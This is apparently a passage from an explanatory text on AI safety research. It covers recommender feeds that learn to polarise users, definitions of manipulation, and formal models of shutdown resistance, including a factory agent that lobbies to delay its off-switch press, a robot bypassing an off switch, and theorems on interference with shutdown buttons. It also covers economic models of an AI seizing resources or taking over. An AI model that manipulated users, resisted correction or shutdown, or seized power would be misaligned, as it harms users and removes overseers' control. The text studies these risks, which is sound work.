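1. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had.
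2. During the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these got few clicks.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts to users who had become more partisan.

It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave the centrist what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with four users it had not been trained on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, heavily simplifying a finding from field research that exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. Their result is evidence that a standard algorithm will find and use such an effect if one exists, but it doesn't show how strongly real users react.

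A crude comparison policy recommended posts at random for the first third of the session, then used only the source with the best record. It scored about as well as the trained feed, which Kasirzadeh and Evans take as evidence that a recommender can do well without exploiting tampering. But about a third of its random posts came from the opposing side, so accidental polarisation may have contributed to its score.

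A system that ignores the future would have no reason to use this strategy, but keeping a system short-sighted is harder than it sounds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems that change the data they later receive. A content feed can do this by driving some users away or changing the interests of those who stay. The effect is sometimes welcome, as when a collision-warning system prevents the crashes it predicts.

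Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when a learner behaves as if it were absent. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers whose average is zero. The intended answer is zero for both, but guessing too high on one makes the other easier to predict later. Ordinary training kept this incentive hidden. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. Some learners then guessed too high, because selection favoured those that had made their later predictions easier.

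In a simulated news feed, the same kind of training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The simulation was built to allow this drift, so the finding is about how much the training method increased it. Companies may apply similar pressure without meaning to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that repeatedly retraining and tuning a short-sighted recommender could favour the versions whose long-term influence on users most increases profit.

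Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed in any copy long enough to benefit from changing it. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

### Removing the reward for influence

Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the feed for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's *original* opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The posts would still affect opinions, but changed opinions would no longer affect the reward, which breaks the chain in the diagram. In the strong-left example, showing the eight right-wing posts would still reduce expected clicks by 2.4. Every later left-wing post would count as 0.4 clicks however partisan the user had become, so the feed would gain nothing by showing the right-wing posts first.

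The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts, so Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on people who have each seen only one post, or assuming that posts do not affect one another. They warn that this remedy could also fail if another variable is a proxy for opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that anyone yet knows how to build a good enough model. A user may develop an interest in politics independently of the feed, and a feed that relied on her old tastes would serve her badly. Updating the model would help her, but designers would then have to separate changes the feed caused from other changes. The proposal also resembles initial reward, so it risks lock-in.

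Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Designers mark part of the world as *delicate* if the agent should not use it as a means to its goal. The agent then evaluates its actions as if they had no effect on the delicate part. In one example, a person stands on a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the path. An agent trained with the new objective evaluates its route as if the person were still there. It gains nothing by pushing, so it takes a longer way round. For a recommender, the delicate part would be the user's preferences.

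Such an agent may still change the delicate part by accident. A feed with no incentive to alter opinions might still choose posts that alter them a great deal, just as the AI that served Derek's ambition made him unhappy. Removing the incentive therefore works best where accidental effects are small. Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on changing reward functions, note that these effects do not appear to be small in Farquhar and colleagues' own recommender simulation.

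Carroll and colleagues (2022) instead propose measuring the changes and penalising them. They train a model on records of past users to predict how a new recommender would alter users' preferences, then compare the predicted preferences with "safe" ones, such as those users would develop if they saw random recommendations. If a user would rate the recommended items at 9 under the induced preferences but only 4 under the safe ones, the difference of 5 counts against the recommender.

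In the study's simulation, reinforcement learning pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted recommender did so less strongly. On the study's own measure, the reinforcement learner scored 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted system, which scored 40 per cent worse than a system trained with the penalty. The result depends on what counts as safe. Random recommendations only approximate having no recommender, and people's opinions can also become more extreme without one. The penalty could also discourage useful changes, such as a growing interest in a subject that a person would not have discovered alone.

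### Which influence counts as manipulation

A paperclip maximiser that wins customers by explaining what paperclips are good for also changes what people want. Carroll, Chan and their co-authors describe four features that definitions of manipulation use to separate such cases from objectionable ones.

An *incentive* exists if influencing people increases the reward the system receives in training. But a system can have an incentive and never act on it, and a language model can copy manipulative writing from its training data without benefiting from the effect on readers. *Intent* also requires the system's behaviour to come from something like planning, which separates a consistent strategy from an accident. Researchers have no agreed way to detect intent.

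*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. This leaves open how much they must know. Users may realise that a feed is personalised but not know what the system has learned about them, and its designers may not know either.

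*Harm* seems the most important feature, but to measure it we need to know what would have happened otherwise. If we use the person's earlier state as the baseline, even learning the news counts as harm. If we instead use the natural course of events, we assume that this course was acceptable.

Because harm is hard to define, some researchers prefer to count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a tutoring program that arranges mathematics exercises to improve a pupil's understanding. The pupil may have asked for this influence, and the program would be useless without it. The broad definition is easier to apply, but designers must still decide which manipulation to allow.

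The paperclip maximiser thought experiment assumes that the machine has an incentive to change what people want and plans to do so, which leaves the questions of whether the change is covert and whether it is harmful. Asking whether people would endorse the change avoids some of the difficulty, but they may answer differently before and after it. In another example from the work on DR-MDPs, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse her later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her diet. She ends up content with fast food and approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified when she first asked for help.

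One test is to ask people in advance how they would like to change, and to ask again afterwards. Facebook, for example, could ask users how much time they want to spend on the site next month and take their answers into account. The change in Alice would fail this test because she approved of it only afterwards. Carroll and colleagues consider the approach promising, but add that platforms have a financial reason to ignore some answers and that some requests may be unethical to fulfil.

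Kanwal and Tran question whether people have settled preferences. They draw on psychology and economics to argue that preferences have several layers, from passing urges to practical goals, identities and lasting values. These layers can conflict, and they change over a lifetime. People also partly construct their preferences as they act, so asking for a preference can help to create it. In well-known experiments, for example, people are more willing to choose a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

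On this view, an AI that people use every day cannot avoid influencing them, so Kanwal and Tran propose limits on that influence. One limits how much conflict the AI may cause between a person's layers of preference. Another requires that the person would not strongly regret the whole course of events afterwards. This second limit uses the person's final preferences, so a contented Alice or a fully converted Bob could satisfy it. Kanwal and Tran need their other limits, including one on manipulation and one on distorted beliefs, to exclude such cases. They describe their model as a sketch and do not test it.

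### Experiments on real feeds

The simulations assume that recommendations can change people. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users in which altering the emotional content of feeds had a very small effect on the emotions users expressed in their own posts. They also cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who gave up Facebook consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Because these people gave up the whole platform, including friends' posts and advertisements, the study cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

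In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly. This is evidence against large, rapid effects from ordinary ranking, though it doesn't rule out effects that build up over years, and many participants had already used the ranked feed for a long time.

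In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move only hostile political posts up or down in volunteers' X feeds during the 2024 US campaign. After ten days, participants' feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when they saw fewer hostile posts and colder when they saw more. An agent that controlled a feed could therefore shift such feelings at least modestly.

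*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, though not in their party loyalty. The study did not test whether the algorithm promoted certain posts *because* changing users' opinions would increase engagement, as user tampering would require. A system that simply promoted popular posts could have had the same effect.

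Switching the algorithm off did not produce a comparable shift in the other direction. Users of the algorithmic feed had started following conservative activists and kept following them after returning to a chronological feed.

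## Delaying or blocking human correction

People who object to what an agent is doing can leave a feed or refuse to buy, but they can also change the agent's goal or switch it off. An optimiser has a reason to prevent this. The paperclip maximiser, for example, would have given up almost 2,900 clips to keep its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the possibility of human override as a drawback for an agent with almost any goal.

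An agent is *corrigible* if it does not resist attempts by authorised people to change its goals or switch it off. An agent prevented from resisting in one way may still resist in another, as a small example in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows. In the example, an AI gets no reward if it stops before finishing its task, and it can decide in advance to ignore requests to stop. Ignoring them is never worse for the AI and sometimes better. If designers make the requests impossible to ignore, the AI's best plan is to sabotage them through a different action, labelled "unplug".

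### A car factory that lobbies

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) models an agent that resists correction by persuasion. The agent runs a factory for 25 time steps, and in each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 and an electric car a reward of 1. People like petrol cars at first because they are cheaper, but gradually discover their disadvantages. At the end of step six, people press a "stop petrol car production" button, which changes the reward for a new petrol car to −2. Holtman gives the agent a perfect model of its world, so it foresees all of this.

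The agent can also build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later or earlier press. Its *lobbying power* is the number of time steps by which one lobbying action moves the press.

- Ten petrol cars earn 20 and nine earn 18, so a step of lobbying costs 2.
- After the press, the agent's best option is ten electric cars, which earn 10. Each step of delay lets it earn 20 instead, a gain of 10.

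Without discounting, lobbying would be worthwhile whenever five actions could delay the button press by more than one step. Holtman uses a discount factor of 0.9, which makes later gains less valuable. Time moves in whole steps, so even weak lobbying can have a large effect. With a lobbying power of 0.1, a single action moves the date of the press from 6 to 6.1, so people press the button at the end of step seven.

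The table shows what the agent does at different levels of lobbying power.

| Lobbying power | Steps spent lobbying | When people press the button | Steps spent on electric cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | After step 6 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 1 | After step 7 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 8 | After step 10 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 12 | After step 14 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 23 | After step 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 19 | After step 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | Never | 0 |
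| 5 | 4 | Never | 0 |

When the agent has a power of 0.8 or 1, people press the button only when the factory's life is over. In every run with a power of 1.5 or more, they never press it. The strongest agent builds 246 petrol cars, compared with 60 without lobbying. It lobbies in only four steps, while the agent with a power of 0.8 lobbies in 23, so the amount of lobbying is a poor guide to how much control people have lost.

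Discounting explains when the agent lobbies and when it gives up. A penalty counts for less the later it comes, so the agent puts off lobbying for as long as it can. With a power of 0.6, it could delay the press from step 14 to step 15 only by lobbying in two more steps. Discounted to the start, that lobbying would subtract about 2.5 from its reward and the extra petrol cars would add only about 2.3, so the agent accepts the earlier press.

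This agent switches the factory to electric cars at once whenever people press the button in time, so a test that only checked the response to a press would show no problem. The agent resists correction only by influencing when people decide to press the button. Holtman uses a single number for lobbying power, which covers the agent's intelligence, any loopholes in the rules against lobbying, and people's ability to resist it.

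### Making the agent indifferent

One remedy is to change the reward for an electric car after the press. If the new reward is 2, ten electric cars earn 20, the same as ten petrol cars did before. The agent then gains nothing from delay, and lobbying still reduces its reward by 2, so it doesn't lobby.

A reward of 2.5 per electric car is too high, because ten electric cars then earn 25, which gives the agent an incentive to make people press the button sooner. With a lobbying power of 0.6, it lobbies twice and brings the press forward from the end of step six to the end of step five. The two lobbying actions reduce its reward by 4, and the extra step of electric production adds 5. Discounting narrows the difference but does not reverse it.

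The designers would have to find the exact balance before switching the agent on. If they waited until the press to choose the reward, the agent could lobby them about that choice too. Holtman builds on an idea of the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, which is to let the agent calculate the balance itself at the moment of the press. The agent then receives a one-off *balancing term*:

f = V(old goal) − V(new goal)

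Here V(old goal) is the reward the agent could have earned from that moment if its old goal had stayed in place, and V(new goal) is what it can earn under the new one. Ignoring discounting, a press after step six works out as follows:

- The agent has already earned 6 × 20 = 120.
- It could have earned 19 × 20 = 380 more under the old goal and will earn 19 × 10 = 190 under the new one.
- The balancing term is 380 − 190 = 190, so its total is 120 + 190 + 190 = 500.

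If people press the button after step 14, the total is 280 + 110 + 110, which is also 500. If electric cars earn 2.5 after the press, the balancing term becomes a penalty of 95 and the total is still 500. A step of lobbying reduces the total to 498. In Holtman's simulations, the agent with the balancing term never lobbies, whatever its lobbying power.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the method from a single button to a terminal through which people can give the agent any new goal. Holtman proves that, until people change the goal, the agent acts exactly as if its present goal would last for ever. He also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls its future goals, provided the terminal meets certain conditions, including a form of isolation from the rest of the world.

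This indifference keeps people in control but does not make their decisions wise. If they change their minds again and return to petrol cars, the agent will not try to stop them. It also does not prepare for a change it can see coming. An agent that plans as if petrol cars will always be the goal might dismantle the equipment for making electric ones.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

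Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what a solution would have to achieve. They consider an agent with a normal goal and a shutdown button, and require that its utility function should:

1. make it shut down if someone presses the button
2. give it no incentive to prevent a press
3. give it no incentive to cause a press
4. make it build other agents, including its successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands
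5. otherwise make it pursue its normal goal.

Holtman's original factory agent fails the second requirement, and the agent that earns 2.5 for an electric car fails the third. An agent that has an incentive to be shut down, but cannot reach the button itself, might do something terrible so that people will press it.

Soares and colleagues argue against simply penalising deception, which they compare to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would look for methods that the penalty did not cover. The researchers think a system that runs such a search is dangerous even if the search fails.

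They then analyse a utility function, based on Armstrong's idea, that compensates the agent when someone presses the shutdown button. The agent does shut down when this happens, but the function has two flaws.

The agent has no reason to make its successors obey the shutdown button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and one version responds to the button while another ignores it but gets slightly more work done. The agent will choose the more productive version, however small the advantage, because the compensation makes up for anything it would lose in a shutdown, including the penalty for leaving machines running.

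The other flaw gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average result without a press is 10. The compensation for a press equals that average, so the agent expects 10 even when the coin lands tails. In a factory, it could likewise arrange a shutdown after every disappointing result.

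Holtman's balancing term depends on the state of the world when the button is pressed, so a press after tails would give the agent only what tails was worth. He proves that his agents meet all five requirements in a large class of model worlds. He attributes part of the problem with successors to Soares and colleagues' model, in which the agent's utility function is outside the world and nothing can damage it. In his own model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent has a reason to protect it, including the part that deals with the button.

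That protection has limits. In one simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its balancing term. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six, then goes back to lobbying. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the Cat has to offer 5,006 cars. But a very large penalty could lead the agent to spend heavily on protection against meteorites, or to give in to anyone who made even an implausible threat to alter its reward function.

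An indifferent agent also has no reason to leave the button alone if tampering with it has some other advantage. In Holtman's simulations, the agent may press or disable the button if doing so raises production by 1 per cent in that step, and refrains if it lowers production by 1 per cent. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser with a balancing term would be indifferent to whether anyone pressed its button, but it might still dismantle the button to use the metal. Designers therefore have to make sure that tampering uses up resources.

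Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces the single goal with five ranked ones. In order of priority, the agent defers to people, preserves their access to the off switch, tells the truth, limits its side effects and does its task. The goals are weighted so that no gain on a lower-ranked goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that this works in a version of the off-switch game, described below. An agent built this way could still make paperclips, but it would no longer be a paperclip maximiser, because making them would be the least important of its five goals.

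### The off-switch game

An agent might also accept correction because it is unsure what people want and can learn from them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It has a plan whose value to her is U, and it can:

- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U
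- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the plan and wait, so that she can allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0).

A rational human allows the plan exactly when U is not negative. Waiting for her decision is therefore never worse for the robot than its other options. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, because she blocks the plan when U is negative.

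Suppose the plan is to double a factory's output. The robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because she cares about the river beside the factory. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she never makes mistakes, she will stop a bad plan, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the robot waits.

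If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, and the owner decides wrongly one time in ten, then acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so the robot bypasses the switch. The table also includes a robot that is 95 per cent sure.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for an owner who is never wrong | Wait for an owner who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
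| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, so the robot should wait only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the owner is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a robot that is 60 per cent sure should wait, but one that is 95 per cent sure should not. The robot's confidence affects this decision even when that confidence is unjustified.

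Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × P(correction)

Here r is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the plan as its value rises. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second part of the formula is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain enough, and the human's decisions are informative enough, to outweigh that loss.

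Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that overestimated its own judgement would deny competent adults an off switch too. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which the human signals her preferences to the robot. When her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

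A robot that is as uncertain as possible about what the human wants would be bad at choosing plans, so designers cannot solve the problem this way. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uncertainty reduces the robot's performance more when it has more plans to choose from. In their model, the robot also learns about the human's wishes only from her decision. If it could learn about them in another way, it might disable the off switch, find out what she wanted, and then decide for itself.

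A paperclip maximiser does not fit this model, because it isn't trying to do what is best for anyone. The owner's decision to press the switch is good evidence about what she wants, but not about which plan makes the most paperclips. Even perfect knowledge of her wishes would give the machine no reason to stop.

Uncertainty about human interests can also fail to make an agent accept correction if its designers describe those interests wrongly. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise everyone's "internal satisfaction". Its programmers assume they can correct it by showing they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain how best to satisfy them, not whether satisfaction is the right goal.

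### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) examines which features of an agent's preferences make it interfere with its shutdown button, either by trying to prevent a press or by trying to cause one. His results do not assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

According to Thornley's First Theorem, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome of a press will try to cause it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 1,000 clips if it stays on and none if it shuts down. It thinks the chance of a press is 50 per cent if it does nothing, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent one and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. It therefore expects 500 clips if it does nothing, 900 if it tries to prevent a press and 100 if it tries to cause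 one, so it tries to prevent it.

The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have a preference about whether it is shut down, because it has to distinguish between better and worse outcomes to do its job well. If it were exactly indifferent between shutting down and making 1,000 clips, it would prefer to stay on if it could make 1,001. The factory agent had the same difficulty, since only an electric-car reward of exactly 2 left it with nothing to gain from a change in the timing.

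An agent can also lack a preference between two options if it has a *preferential gap*, meaning that it does not rank either at least as high as the other. A small improvement to one option need not change this. For example, a person who cannot choose between two very different careers might still be undecided if one paid slightly more. An agent with a preferential gap between shutting down and staying on could leave its shutdown button alone without having to value the two outcomes exactly equally.

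The Third Theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the larger the losses it will accept now to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed later. Suppose a factory makes 100 clips a day, and people will shut it down for good ten days from now unless the agent prevents it. The agent would give up to 100γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) clips today to prevent the shutdown, where γ is its daily discount factor.

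| Discount factor γ | Most the agent would give up today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 clips |
| 0.9 | 349 clips |
| 0.99 | 9,044 clips |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would have little incentive to manipulate its stop button, but it would also be useless for any project that took more than a few days. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law paper about interrupting AI systems, emphasises that what makes an agent useful can also strengthen this incentive.

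Thornley intends the theorems as a guide for engineers. An agent that satisfies all the conditions will interfere with its shutdown button, so a safe agent must violate at least one. Designers need a condition that they can train a useful agent to violate, and violating it must help keep the agent under control. On a first look, Thornley finds no condition that clearly meets both requirements.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, connect his problem to the off-switch game. They point out that standard shutdown models let the agent block or cause a shutdown but not defer to a human who knows more, and they add that option.

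### Whether a request to stop would change the agent's mind

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that these results show that AI poses an existential risk. The case for existential risk requires agents that would resist a request to stop even when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Some current systems have resisted shutdown during harmless tasks in experiments, but this is much weaker evidence.

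His main objection concerns one of Thornley's conditions, which is that the agent does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, who picks up something disgusting and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating it to leaving it alone, but he also prefers dropping it to disobeying. Thornley's First Theorem describes what an agent does when nobody has asked it to stop. Thorstad adds an earlier stage at which people can make that request, and argues that it could affect the agent in two ways:

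- The agent learns something. People who urgently ask it to stop probably have a reason, so it should think a disaster more likely if it continues. It may then prefer to shut down even if it doesn't mind tampering with the button.
- The agent's options change. If it respects people's wishes, it will see defying a request as worse than tampering with a button that nobody has mentioned. It then breaks Thornley's condition.

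Both replies depend on the agent caring about people. A request to stop would stop Thorstad's agent, but it gives a paperclip maximiser a stronger reason to resist, because the maximiser treats it mainly as a sign that someone is about to press the button. Suppose the maximiser will make 1,000 clips if it stays on, and it can cut the chance of a press to 5 per cent. If the chance was 10 per cent before the request, cutting it would have saved 50 clips on average. If the request raises the chance to 90 per cent, cutting it saves 850.

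Thorstad recognises that his objection fails for an agent with little concern for human preferences, but he thinks anyone who expects such agents has to justify that expectation. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent could often fall short of this without ignoring emphatic warnings of catastrophe, just as his dog disobeys him but will not eat him.

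In another formal argument, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to connect shutdown resistance to training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in its training situations. They then place the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and others lead to states it can keep returning to. They show that a sufficiently patient agent would avoid shutdown under most of these reward functions, by swapping rewards between states as Turner and colleagues did in their work on power.

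Thorstad objects that training makes some of these functions much more likely than others, and he raises the same objection to Turner and colleagues' theorems. He argues that current AI systems apply what they have learned to new situations, though imperfectly. If so, an agent that has learned to honour requests to stop would probably honour unfamiliar ones too.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano is even more optimistic, arguing that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility self-reinforcing, because a roughly corrigible agent would help correct its remaining faults. *The Veto Variable* leans toward the opposite view but acknowledges that no existing result settles the question.

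Thorstad also warns that mistaken fears about shutdown could lead designers to build less useful systems. His example is a proposal, building on Thornley's work, to give an agent preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers more paperclips to fewer whether it lasts ten days or 20, but has no preference between lasting ten days and lasting 20. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained coin-collecting agents to behave roughly this way in small grid worlds.

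In Thorstad's illustration, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both available coins. Cullen and colleagues' training aims for an agent that makes both episode lengths equally likely, so it would press the button only half the time, even if the extra steps offered a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax". The loss matters if people want the coins, but if the designers chose the wrong goal, the same training makes the agent less likely to keep itself running to pursue that goal.

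## When a paperclip maker would trade and when it would seize

A paperclip maker that nobody can switch off may still buy its wire. People's consent stops mattering to it only once seizing what it needs uses up fewer resources than buying it. Economists have tried to model when an AI would reach that point.

### The jungle economy

Most economic models assume that people keep what they own until they agree to part with it. In 2007 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein dropped that assumption. In their *jungle economy*, a stronger agent can take what a weaker one holds. Gans extends this model with a paperclip-making AI that starts with nothing. He ranks people by strength s, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and writes f(s) for what people at strength s hold.

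An allocation of resources is an equilibrium if no agent could do better by taking something from a weaker one. Gans's first proposition is that the AI ends up with everything if it is stronger than the strongest person and still has a use for one more unit when it already holds all the others. In any other allocation, someone weaker would have something the AI could use, so the AI would take it.

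The second condition might fail at first, since a machine that can make paperclips only from steel has no use for a forest. But in Gans's model, the AI can invest in better technology, and one that is good enough at research could find a use for the forest too. If spending θ on research lets it extract r(θ) in resources, it keeps r(θ) − θ, so it continues until the last unit spent on research brings in only one more unit of resources.

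The model leaves out some of the protection people have in reality. In the model, a strong enough agent can take things without further loss, and weak agents cannot form coalitions. Police forces and armies are coalitions, so an AI could be stronger than any individual and still be much weaker than a state.

### How much power to buy

A new factory AI has no special ability to seize things, so Gans makes it pay for strength. Reaching strength y costs c(y), and the AI can then take everything that weaker people hold. It is left with

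∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

A little more strength brings in f(y) and costs c′(y), the marginal cost of power. Gans's second proposition gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the AI to take everything:

- f(s) is greater than c′(s) at every level of strength.
- Holdings never rise faster with strength than the marginal cost of power does, and f(1) is still greater than c′(1).

Suppose that people hold 10 at every level of strength, which makes 10 in total. The table compares three costs of power.

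| Cost of reaching strength s | Marginal cost | Strength the AI buys | Takes | Spends on power | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4s² | 8s | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 10s² | 20s | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 12s | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cost of 4s², the marginal cost rises only to 8, so even the strongest people are worth robbing. The AI takes everything, but spends two fifths of it on power instead of paperclips. With a cost of 10s², the marginal cost reaches 10 at half strength and the AI stops there. Taking everything would use up all 10 units it gained.

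Making power more expensive in this way helps only the stronger half. The weaker half still lose everything, because the first steps towards power remain cheap. If the cost is 12s instead, every step costs more than it brings in, so the AI buys no power and has to trade.

The AI must also be able to fund each step from what it has already taken. It can do this in the first two cases because overpowering the weakest people takes almost nothing. Now suppose that power requires 4s² and that the AI also needs one unit of equipment before it can take anything. Seizing everything would still leave it with 5, but it starts with nothing. It could trade honestly at first, selling paperclips to earn that unit, and then use it to begin seizing.

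### Helpers that the AI cannot control

Gans goes on to argue that a paperclip maximiser might choose to stay weak. He makes two assumptions:

1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with goals of their own.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in accumulating it.

Under these assumptions, the paperclip maker can become powerful only by switching on a helper whose goal is power. The helper would soon be stronger than the paperclip maker and would use everything it could get, including the paperclip maker's wire, to gain more power. The paperclip maker would end up with no clips instead of some, so it leaves the helper switched off. This is Gans's third proposition, and it puts the AI in the same position as a person deciding whether to switch on a paperclip maximiser.

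A research helper is safer because it has no power and its maker can withhold resources from it. It would not switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason.

Gans concludes that such an AI would get all its resources through voluntary trade, so its existence could not make people worse off. That holds only if the AI does not change what people want. In Dai and Koh's model of targeted advertising, everyone who buys does so voluntarily, but many end up worse off, judged by how much they valued the product before the advertising.

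The paperclip maker could give the helper the same goal, so that the helper would have no reason to betray it. People find it hard to turn their values into code, but the paperclip maker's goal may already be code. Copying the goal works if it is a separate part of the program that another AI can use, but is harder if it is spread through a large neural network along with everything else the system has learned.

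Gans considers a similar idea, a helper whose goal is to gather resources and hand them over. He thinks it would have the same problem as the machine that keeps counting its million paperclips. The helper could never be certain that its maker would not need it again, so it would refuse to switch itself off and might withhold resources to gain more power. He accepts that his result fails if an AI can improve itself directly and commit its later versions to its original goal. In a column about the model, he adds that the greater risk is a person who builds an AI to acquire power.

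Even an unreliable helper could be worth building for a paperclip maximiser, which doesn't mind risk. Suppose it can earn 0.1 units by trading, while a loyal helper would bring it 6 and a disloyal one would leave it with nothing. It should build the helper if the chance of loyalty is better than 1 in 60. If a loyal helper could bring it most of a galaxy, a chance of one in a billion could be enough. A cautious person might wait for someone else to solve the control problem, but the maximiser doesn't expect anyone else to fill the galaxy with paperclips.

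*The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) discusses Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which this kind of reasoning goes wrong. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers to bring his victim $1 million in exchange for a wallet containing $10. If the victim thinks the mugger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping his word, the offer is worth $100 on average, so he should hand over the wallet. Naudé, who then regarded existential risk from AI as science fiction, says that using expected utility properly requires either a bounded utility function or a rule for ignoring tiny probabilities. An AI with one of these safeguards would be more likely to behave as Gans predicts. A strict paperclip maximiser has neither, so it would refuse to build the helper only if it thought betrayal was practically certain.

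### Growth after a takeover

Gans's AI divides up a fixed stock of resources. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model an economy that keeps growing after an AI has taken control of it. The AI can use output to build more machines or to make the good it values, which they call C†:

change in K = Y − C† − δK

Here K is the stock of machines, Y is total output and δ is the share of machines that wears out. The same equation describes an AI that serves people, with human consumption in place of C†. If C† is paperclips, people get no food or energy, and their chance of survival falls to zero at once.

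After a takeover, the economy could grow faster than it ever has. Once machines do all the work, including management, output is proportional to the stock of computers and robots, which Growiec and Prettner expect to grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. At 25 per cent, output doubles about every three years. Without a takeover, they assume long-run growth of 1.75 per cent a year, which doubles output about every forty years. Because the faster growth would come from machines, it would not show that people were doing well.

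Extinction could also come later. Suppose the AI values the food people eat but not their fresh water, and at first it cannot produce one without the other. People would live well until the AI invented a way to produce the food without the water. They could not foresee this from a long record of good treatment, because the AI's goal would have been the same all along.

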